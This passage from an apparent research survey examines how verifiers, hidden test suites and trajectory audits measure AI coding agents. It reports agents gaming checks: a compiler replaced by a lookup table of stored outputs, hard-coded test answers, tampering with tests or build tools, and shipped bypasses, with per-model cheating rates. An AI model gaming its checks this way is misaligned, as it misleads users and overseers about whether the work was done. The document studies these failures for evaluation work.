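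They then asked how many tries are worth making if false positives carry a penalty. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. They shuffled the order of the 200 programs 1,000 times and averaged the results. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

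The best limit can be so low because another try is worthwhile only if the next approved program is likely enough to be right. If a false positive does c times as much harm as a correct program does good, the probability that it is right must be above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4. Later approvals come mostly from hard exercises, as in the earlier example with easy and hard tasks. Only 29% of approvals on the hard tasks in that example were right, so continuing would be worthwhile only if c were below 0.4.

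The low limits therefore depend on how heavily errors are penalized, and they don't mean that more tries reduce the number of correct programs. Precision fell much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for the others, and their best limits were much higher, especially when the penalty for errors was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

They also read ten false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers, which the original tests missed because they used only integers. Others were correct but too slow for the larger inputs. Some of the measured errors are debatable because the exercise instructions didn't specify how to handle an unusual input, and the extended tests accepted only one of the reasonable choices.

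### Choosing at each step of a solution

In the experiments so far, the verifier judged only finished work. Math problems allow a test of step-by-step selection because the known final answer can serve as the gold label. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared several kinds of search on 23 sets of math problems, using one language model and one process reward model throughout:

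| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 survivors | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Perfect choice among 8 complete solutions | 79.8% |

More than tripling the candidates per step did not help. Beam search was statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8, although it generated far more text. The two methods that kept a single candidate per step did slightly worse than best-of-8, but the p-values were around 0.04 and many methods were compared, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

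The verifier's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect verifier's scores would show some decline, because a solution that is sound ten steps from the end can still go wrong. Still, step-by-step search has to make its early choices with the least reliable scores. Cinquin and colleagues did not compare short problems with long ones, so their results don't show whether tree search falls further behind as solutions get longer.

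Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, found clearer harm. They used a small math model and a process reward model trained on math, and tested them on science, commonsense and logic questions as well. Their beam search kept five partial solutions, tried five continuations of each, and ranked the resulting candidates by the product of their step scores.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves |
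|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no search | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Beam search, highest score wins | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, majority vote at the end | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 56.6% |
| 25 solutions, votes weighted by score | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |

Beam search helped on the two sets of math problems but did worse than no search on the other three datasets. On ScienceQA it lost 11 points. Much of that loss seems to come from how the final answer was chosen, because a majority vote among the surviving solutions scored 62.1%. Right answers survived the search, but the verifier often ranked a wrong one highest.

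Fadeeva and colleagues tested how the harm depends on the budget by raising the number of survivors and the number of continuations per survivor together, from 1 to 8. Beam search began to get worse at about 3 on ScienceQA (9 candidates per step) and about 5 on OlympiadBench (25 candidates per step). It remained competitive on MATH, the dataset closest to the verifier's training data. Each curve comes from only 100 questions, so the turning points are approximate. The pattern agrees with the losses Dalal and colleagues found when beam search used perplexity scores.

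The verifier's unfamiliarity with the subject is a more likely cause of these differences than solution length. The decline began earliest on ScienceQA, which had the shortest solutions, averaging 3.0 steps compared with 4.6 for OlympiadBench and 8.4 for MATH.

A verifier can mislead a search without making a mistake. On a problem about prime numbers in a sequence, beam search calculated the sequence's terms up to the 21st and never began the proof. Nearly every step scored 1.000 because the calculations were correct, while the steps of a successful proof scored between 0.90 and 0.99. The verifier measured the correctness of each step but not its progress toward a proof. Agents can also take many correct actions that may not advance the task, such as reading one more file.

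Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. Multiplying its score by the step score raised beam search's average accuracy across the five datasets from 46.0% to 53.6%. Their full method reached 63.1%. It accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on both scores, repeats the process to get several solutions, and takes a majority vote. Random acceptance keeps the solutions varied, so one inflated score has less influence on the result.

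They also tested the effect of worse scores by converting each score to log-odds, adding normally distributed noise, and converting it back to a probability. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, and on ScienceQA it fell more for beam search than for their method. This design is useful because the experimenter controls exactly how much worse the proxy is. However, the added noise is random, whereas the preference for correct but useless steps is systematic, so a method could withstand the noise and still fail on the prime number problem.

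### Coding agents

Studies of coding agents usually hide a benchmark's tests from the search and use them as the gold label, although SWE-bench Verified's tests have their own defects. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* compares several proxies this way, using 16 runs for each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. In its main method, an agent explores the project and writes a checklist of weighted requirements. A language model then marks each requirement as met or unmet without running the code, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met.

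| How the final run was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a model judging the code change directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists captured roughly 60% of the possible gain for both models and kept their lead as the number of runs increased to 16. Agent-written tests did worse than both kinds of judge that only read the code, so running code doesn't automatically make a verifier stronger.

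The checklist was sometimes right when it disagreed with the hidden tests. In a sample of tasks, GPT-5 reviewed cases where a code change passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It considered 54% of the checklist's objections useful, often because the change missed the root cause or an edge case. It found most of the rest redundant or too prescriptive. GPT-5 had also graded the checklists, so it may have approved of its own mistakes. Still, some of the apparent proxy error in these experiments is probably error in the gold label.

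*Agentic Rubrics* varies the number of runs but not the length of the tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which is more relevant to length, introduces Scout, a small verifier trained to find the first mistake in an agent's record. Using Scout to choose among about three runs per task raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 75.6% to 78.0%. With five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The number of runs was fixed, so these results don't show how the benefit changes with the search budget.

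The same paper tested whether six large general-purpose models could find the first mistake in failed runs. The best accuracy was 63% on science tasks, which averaged 10 steps, 27% on software tasks, which averaged 28, and 32% on command-line tasks, which averaged 33. Length may not be the cause of these differences, because the tasks are different kinds of work and the longest runs did not have the lowest accuracy. According to the paper, accuracy also falls with length within each kind of task, but there is a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

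Choosing among runs depends more on whether a judge can tell that a run failed at all. The paper reports that this does not get harder with length, because the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 88% on command-line runs and 70% on software runs. But 75% of the command-line runs had failed, compared with 51% of the software runs, so a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 86% and 68%. The difference between the judges' scores is therefore weak evidence about the effect of length, and both F1 scores were only slightly better than those from calling every run a failure.

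Zou and colleagues, whose small verifier reconsiders only a few actions per run, varied how often the search intervenes. In a preliminary study, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks when the search compared candidates only as the agent was finishing its work, and 76.0% when it compared them at every step. Comparing them at regular intervals did not give the same benefit. This suggests that the effect of a search depends on when it compares candidates as well as how often.

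The differences are small and call for caution. One version of the verifier requested alternatives on 0.45% of steps, or about once in every five runs, yet the agent solved 76.9% of tasks with it, against 75.5% without a verifier. That 1.4-point gain is no larger than the reported uncertainty on the baseline alone. Zou and colleagues also set the verifier's thresholds for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the 500 test tasks. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is cleaner because they used one threshold for every version of the verifier and didn't tune it for that model. The selective verifier raised that model's success rate from 72.6% to 74.3%, while comparing candidates at every step made almost no difference.

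### Varying search and length together

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, come closest to the full grid. Their agents answered 100 difficult questions by searching the web. The researchers limited the number of searches to vary how long each run could be, and extended some runs by telling the agent to keep looking after it had answered. They also varied the number of separate runs from 1 to 32.

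Extending runs once raised GLM-4.5's success rate from 19% to 27%, but further extensions helped less and eventually lowered it. Sampling more runs raised the chance that at least one was right (pass@k) from 16% to 67% for GLM-4.5. Selecting the right run was harder. For another model, K2, at least one of 16 runs was right on about 34% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only about 12%.

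Zeng and colleagues had the same model search the web again to check each answer it proposed. GLM-4.5 used about 18 searches to check an answer, compared with 75 to find one. With eight runs, weighting the votes by the verifier's confidence raised success from 35.7% to 45%. Checking is unusually easy here because the verifier can compare a proposed answer with each clue in the question, whereas a verifier for a large code change has no such list of clues.

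The experiments differ in what they vary:

| Experiment | Search budget | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1 to 60,000 answers | Not varied |
| Stroebl and colleagues | 1 to 200 attempts | Not varied |
| Cinquin and colleagues | 6 or 20 candidates per step | Not varied |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | 1 to 64 candidates per step | Not varied |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* | 1 to 16 runs | Not varied |
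| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | Fixed for each benchmark | Differs between kinds of task |
| Zou and colleagues | 3 candidates, on some or all steps | Not varied |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 to 32 runs | Limit on searches per run |

None of these experiments measures how a verifier's errors change when search budget and task length both increase. Zeng and colleagues combined two limits on run length with one, two, four and eight runs, but they reported only pass@k and majority votes for those combinations and didn't use a verifier. Their limits also control how long an agent works on a question, not how much work the question requires. Having a verifier choose among those runs, and recording how often it approved its choice, would at least show whether longer runs produce wrong answers that are harder to reject.

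## Hidden test suites for long coding tasks

Zeng and colleagues could score each run by comparing a short answer with the correct one. A large program has no single correct answer, but an experimenter can run it, so a second, hidden test suite is the most practical gold label for long coding tasks. The agent may run the visible suite any number of times, and the search uses those scores to choose between candidates. The experimenter runs the hidden suite separately and never shows the agent the results.

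Stroebl and colleagues used this design for short exercises, where each program is a single function. In a longer task, hidden tests can also check whether the parts of a program work together. In one task from Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench benchmark, an agent builds a database that answers queries in SQL. The visible tests check separately that SELECT picks columns, JOIN matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. A hidden test that combines these commands might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only the large departments.

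Agents often wrote separate code for each command. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its GROUP BY code could not find the columns that JOIN had added.

### Writing fair hidden tests

The hidden tests must not require anything that the specification doesn't. Otherwise correct programs will fail them, and the gap will include the test writer's mistakes.

These mistakes are common even in carefully reviewed benchmarks, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too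 wide and checked for behavior that the task did not describe. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other faults.

OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of the reviewed tasks. These tasks were unusually hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective.

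One safeguard is a reference solution that passes both suites. Every SpecBench task has one, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* also requires its official solutions to get full marks on the hidden tests. A passing reference solution proves that the tests can be passed, but other correct programs may still fail them. For example, the original human fix for the `get_annotation` task passes because the same code change introduced both the function and the tests that import it.

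A stricter check is to have a few programmers write solutions from the specification and visible tests alone, then investigate every hidden test that any solution fails. This would be a lot of work for a 50,000-line program. It would take less work for a reviewer to match each hidden test to the part of the specification that requires the behavior it tests.

### Keeping the tests hidden

Even when the test files are hidden, an agent can get hold of the answers in other ways. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists several, including published solutions, scoring files the agent can edit, predictable test-case generators and feedback that reveals the target. The score can be invalid even if the agent breaks no rules, since an ordinary web search may turn up the solution.

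In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) describe a more secure arrangement for 26 long engineering tasks. When an agent submits its work, they copy only the agreed files to a separate offline environment and run clean copies of the checking code there, without any packages the agent installed. Before accepting a task, they told agents to score as high as possible without doing the work, and gave some of these agents the verifier's source code.

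In the main evaluation, 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) included an attempt to exploit the scoring. One model tried and failed to guess the random seeds behind the hidden cases. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

Isolation can't remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some SWE-bench problems. While solving one task, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes that a new version had added the `edit_only` parameter. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description did not explicitly specify it. Memorized details raise the hidden score, so they can make the gap look smaller than it would be on new work.

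If experimenters adjust the agent each time they see its score on the hidden suite, they are optimizing against the hidden tests too. The final measurement then needs tests that nobody has used for tuning.

### How the gap changes with program size

SpecBench, released in May 2026, has 30 tasks. Their reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models.

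They define the gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. This differs from an approval rate minus a gold success rate, because a program that passes 97% of the visible tests contributes 97% instead of counting as rejected. Their results therefore don't give precision among approved, which would be the share of programs passing every visible test that also pass every hidden one.

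Visible scores were close to 100% for nearly all the models, so only the hidden scores clearly distinguished strong models from weak ones. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest models had some gap.

The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's lines of code, with an R² of 0.21. Their abstract gives the increase as 28 points without mentioning the percentile, so readers could easily mistake it for growth in the average gap. The average rose too, but they don't say by how much. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

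An R² of 0.21 means that size is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular run. Several other things also change with size in this benchmark, apart from the general difficulty of the tasks:

- Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines use Python. None of the tasks in the largest group do.
- An agent gets at most ten minutes per search step, or twenty for compilers, however large the program is.
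- The visible suite hardly grows. It averages 53 tests for the small programs and 54 for the large ones, so coverage falls from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one.

The thin coverage may explain much of the trend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections between features multiply faster than the tests of individual features. If so, the slope depends partly on how many visible tests they wrote. A version of SpecBench in which the number of visible tests grows in proportion to program size would show how much of the increase remains.

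Staged tasks give more direct evidence that errors carry forward. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages and write their own tests, which serve as the proxy verifier. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, it also passed the hidden tests 71% of the time if the previous stage had succeeded and 24.5% if it had failed. Part of this difference probably comes from hard tasks on which agents fail at every stage. But agents also rarely noticed their own earlier errors, which would also produce such a difference.

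The agents' own tests were a weak signal of whether an attempt would pass the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 53% passed the hidden tests when the agent's final tests passed, compared with 48% when the agent's final tests failed.

### How the gap changes with search

In SpecBench, one search step is a session in which an agent edits a whole program and runs the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies for deciding what to edit next:

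- AIDE builds a tree of programs. It picks the most promising one so far and has the agent debug or improve it, or it starts a new draft.
- Linear keeps revising one program and submits the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises one program at a time, but it keeps the version with the best visible score.

No strategy was best for all three agents. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with every strategy. Codex got its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

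As agents took more steps, the average gap for the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout. It rose later in the search with AIDE and Linear and was flatter with Autoresearch. In the worst runs, measured by the 90th percentile, the gap remained high and often grew.

Zhao and colleagues plot only the gap at each step, not the hidden score, so the curves can't show whether the programs got worse. The curves also combine tasks of all sizes. Zhao and colleagues varied both program size and search steps, so their data could show whether search widens the gap more on large programs, but they report the two effects separately.

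In one run, search did cause harm. Codex, using AIDE to build a C compiler, first wrote a real but incomplete one. It later ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table. The new "compiler" recognized each test program and produced the stored output without compiling anything.

| Program | Length | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
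|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Stopping the search earlier would have left the user with a partly working compiler.

An appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper reports an earlier experiment by the same group, which followed agents for 100 steps as they tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors). The agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, but the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with that kernel. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but not on the hidden one rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100.

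The experimenters count all these cases as reward hacking, which seems too broad. If an agent doubles the speed of an operation that takes 1% of training time, training speeds up by only about 0.5%, and measurement noise could hide that. The improvement would be real but not very useful. The result is still a warning about long searches, since the visible gains increasingly failed to carry over.

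They also tried having the agent review its own search history for signs of reward hacking. A review after each large visible gain cut the reward hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second benchmark of algorithm problems.

Choosing runs by visible score can still help when visible scores are well above hidden ones. Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on each task and scored 21 of the tasks on both visible and hidden cases, using the same formula. The visible scores were 18 points higher on average. Picking the run with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from perfect selection.

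The benefit was smaller on the eight software tasks, where selection captured a third of the possible gain. About one software run in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. Across all 21 tasks, selection tended to capture less of the possible gain where the gap was larger (a rank correlation of −0.81).

Cole and colleagues also compared more attempts with longer ones. On five tasks, they gave two models either one full-length run or two half-length runs, keeping the half-length run with the higher visible score. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. Even with perfect selection between the two half-length runs, the full-length run would have scored 3.4 points higher.

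### Adding more visible tests

An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues kept the hidden suite fixed and compared three visible suites: the usual single-feature tests, those tests plus some combinations, and a fuller suite with combinations about as difficult as the hidden ones.

Adding tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help when an agent can combine the features but has had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

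That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each test counts for 9 points and the improvement is about three tests. If the new visible tests are harder, the gap can also shrink because the agent fails more of them, so the hidden score would be a better measure of whether the extra tests helped.

### Gaming, unfinished work and the choice of tests

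Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". They argue that a program that meets the specification should have no gap, because the hidden tests add no requirements and the reference solution passes both suites. A positive gap then means that the visible score overstates how well the program meets the specification.

This is a good argument for using the gap to measure overstatement, but the gap doesn't show that the agent gamed the tests. Suppose an honest agent writes an unfinished program in which each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent. The program passes 95% of single-feature tests but only 81% of tests that combine four features, a gap of 14 points. With eight features per test, it passes 66% and the gap is 29 points. If the hidden tests for larger programs combine more features, the gap will grow with program size even when no agent tries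 to cheat.

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the finished programs supports this reading. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Programs whose features did not work together were much more common, especially among weaker models, and Zhao and colleagues say that these were not deliberate reward hacking. Using the gap to measure cheating would therefore greatly overstate how often agents cheat.

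They also measured a gap in Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and that nobody had optimized against SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests for the compiler task and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 hidden tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

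A C compiler should reject invalid programs, so it is reasonable to test for this. But Zhao and colleagues elsewhere describe their hidden tests as combining features from the visible suite, and these tests don't do that. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would have a 20-point gap.

The comparison may also make Claude's C Compiler look better than it is. Its developers built it using a large public collection of C tests, and 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from that collection, so those tests may not have been hidden from them. If the compiler passes all 150, it passes about 66% of the other 149, and its gap on those is 31 points.

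A small gap can be misleading too. On the compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, since any hidden suite is finite. They also note that they tested only 30 tasks with a limited set of agents and search strategies.

The size of the gap depends on how the hidden tests differ from the visible ones. Cole and colleagues found an average gap of 10.6 points on tasks where both sets of cases came from the same kind of source. On tasks where the hidden cases were different by design, the average was 23.8 points, but it drops to 9.0 without two tasks whose hidden cases come from machines or regions that do not appear in the visible data. Gaps from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even if both use visible and hidden tests.

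A second hidden suite would make the gap easier to interpret. It would contain new single-feature tests, written in the same way as the visible ones. With invented scores, two programs might look like this:

| | Visible single-feature tests | New single-feature tests | Hidden combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Program B | 98% | 10% | 5% |

Program A's features mostly work individually but fail when combined. Program B is overfit to the visible tests. Both programs have large gaps between their scores on the visible tests and on the combination tests, so those two suites alone can't explain the cause. The extra suite helps distinguish the two causes, but it can't show intent, because an agent can overfit without meaning to.

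Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that a gap alone is a poor detector of cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Runs that a judge labeled as reward hacking had much larger gaps between public and held-out scores, but most of the other runs also did slightly worse on the held-out data. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so some agreement between its labels and those scores was inevitable. On programming problems that made cheating easy, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge detected clear cases well and that hidden tests added very little. Reading the agent's record is therefore a better way to tell gaming from inability, particularly for projects like those in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which are meant to be hard to verify with any single test.

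### Testing the wrong part of the work

Hidden tests can miss a serious failure if they check something other than what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table (an interactive component for web pages) in a different programming framework. The agents had to deliver a library that other developers could add to their own applications. An existing table served as the specification, which left little doubt about the required behavior.

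The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A library can't run in a browser by itself, so the tests need a demo application that uses it. The agents never saw the test code. In one condition, the tests were hidden entirely. In the other two, the agents could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, so the tests served as a proxy verifier.

GitHub's Copilot agent ran three times in each condition with each of two models. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demo used the library to select rows, sort, resize columns and move around the table with the keyboard.

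| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with missing or unused library functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Could run them, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Could run them, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
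| GPT-5.5 | Could run them, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Could run them, without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

In the seven runs with missing or unused functions, the agent put the tested behavior directly into the demo. Some libraries contained working code that the demo never called, and others lacked the functions. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. All seven scored at least 221, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

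Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library functions and rerunning the tests. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, but 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose demo did use the library.

Access to the tests also helped in some runs. Eleven runs used them, and in four of those, Claude passed every test with a demo that used the library for all four functions. No run without the tests passed more than 189 of them. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library had none of these faults.

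The experiment covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common the problem is. The agents also worked much longer when they had the tests. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with them and 17 to 27 without, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work. The two sets of instructions differed in more than the warning, so it's hard to say whether the warning helped.

Ma and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because a correct library would pass all 222 tests and the agents had no access to the test code. But more browser tests of the same kind would not have exposed the missing libraries, since the agent's demo could pass those too. The gold tests have to use the library through a demo that the agent didn't write.

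The researchers wrote a separate demo for each library from the six runs without access to the tests, because those agents had not built demos. This was laborious and introduced errors. One demo supplied keyboard behavior that the library lacked, and when they removed that behavior, the score fell from 170 to 148. One hidden demo can test every run if the specification states exactly how other programs will call the library. Without those details, the hidden tests will reject correct libraries that merely use different names.

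## Auditing the record of what the agent did

A hidden test suite checks only the finished work, so a low score, as in SpecBench, can come from either gaming or inability. A pass also doesn't show whether the agent understood the bug or found a working edit by chance.

A trajectory audit looks for these differences in the record of the agent's commands, their outputs and the files it changed. *SWE-Marathon* points out that in a final check, an agent that tries a shortcut and then removes it looks like an honest failure, and one whose shortcut works looks like an honest success.

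Audits don't replace hidden tests, because an agent can work carefully and honestly, still write a wrong program, and leave no sign of the mistake in its record.

### Carrying out an audit

The experimenter should write the rubric before reading any runs, because the definition of cheating can change the result a great deal. In EvilGenie, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents 145 clearly specified programming problems. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of its solutions. In another 20.7%, it wrote a heuristic that could not solve the problem in general, such as code that handles small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Claude Code's cheating rate is 2.1% if the rubric excludes these heuristics and 22.8% if it counts the heuristics as cheating. Counting them raises the rate for OpenAI's Codex only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

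The rubric should also distinguish between an attempt to cheat, a bypass still present in the submitted work, and a bypass that the verifier accepted. It needs a rule for odd but harmless behavior too. For example, Google's Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

A language model then screens every run against the rubric. It should receive the full record, including the agent's reasoning where available, but not the proxy verifier's verdict or the search budget, since either could influence its judgment. The model and prompt should stay the same for all budgets and task lengths.

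Finally, people review a random sample of the flagged runs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. Here are invented results for 1,000 runs:

| | Runs | Reviewed | Cheating found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 140 | 70 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 860 | 100 | 5 | 43 |

The model flagged 14% of runs, but the estimated cheating rate is 16.3%. Its sensitivity, the share of cheating runs it flags, is 120 out of 163, or 74%. Its specificity, the share of honest runs it leaves unflagged, is 98%.

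Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs. The reviewers found 5 missed cases in a sample of 100, so the 860 unflagged runs could contain anywhere from 14 to 97. Even if the reviewers had found none, there could still be about 25. Many audits review only the flagged runs, which corrects false alarms but not misses. It is better for reviewers to spend much of their time on unflagged runs, especially those that the proxy verifier approved, since only approved runs can be false positives. The experimenter should publish the model's raw flag rate alongside the corrected estimate, so that readers can see how much the correction depends on the human sample.

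### Attempts and successes in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon*, released in June 2026, includes one of the largest published audits of long runs. Its 20 tasks are software projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as rebuilding a large system in another programming language. Each of 13 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. The runs averaged 27 million tokens, and every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts.

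A language-model judge read each run's record, submitted files, logs and verifier output. It gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the code and commands did and not on how the agent described them. The researchers then defined three tiers, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Tier | Rule | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Score of at least 0.3: the agent took some action that looked like an exploit | 179 (13.8%) |
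| Shipped bypass | Score of at least 0.85: the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass | 132 (10.2%) |
| Successful exploit | Shipped bypass that earned the reward | 0 |

Few scores fell between the two cut-offs, so moving either one slightly would not change the results much. The exploits included tampering with tests or build tools, storing expected answers, and using software that the task prohibited to do the work.

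These attempts did not create a gap, because the verifier rejected all 132 shipped bypasses. A verifier that accepted them all and rejected no correct work would have had a gap of at least 10 points from the same agent behavior. The attempt rate shows how often agents try to bypass the verifier, but an experimenter also needs the verifier's verdicts to find out how often they succeed.

*SWE-Marathon* had unusually strong defenses. Before release, the researchers told agents to look for ways to cheat, and fixed 12 exploits found this way. The paper also cites a study in which more than 15% of tasks across five command-line benchmarks had verifiers that agents could exploit. Even so, some rejected *SWE-Marathon* runs passed a large share of the ordinary tests and got zero only because a separate anti-cheating check caught them. A search that ranked runs by the share of ordinary tests passed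 could have selected those runs.

The figure of zero successful exploits supports only the conclusion that no detected bypass earned a reward. The judge had access to the verifier's output, which probably made it easier to recognize bypasses that the verifier had already caught. If both the verifier and the judge missed a bypass, the audit would count it as an honest success. The researchers audited each run only once and did not measure how many exploits the judge missed, so they describe their rates as lower bounds.

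Cheating rates varied widely between models. In 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass 26% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.5%. The agent software also seemed to matter. In an analysis of failed runs on half of the tasks, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another. The cheating rate found in an audit of one agent is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

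That analysis also shows that gaming can't always be separated from inability. Of 526 failures, it attributed 42% to faulty implementations, 31% to running out of time and 15% to reward hacking. But it counted a run as reward hacking if there was any sign of cheating, whatever else had gone wrong. One agent turned to cheating only after it concluded that the honest task was infeasible, so its failure reflects both gaming and inability. Exploit attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, which may make them more attractive when the honest route is long.

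### How to score runs that cheated

After an audit flags a run, the experimenter must decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

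METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on the treatment of runs with detected cheating:

| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
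| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

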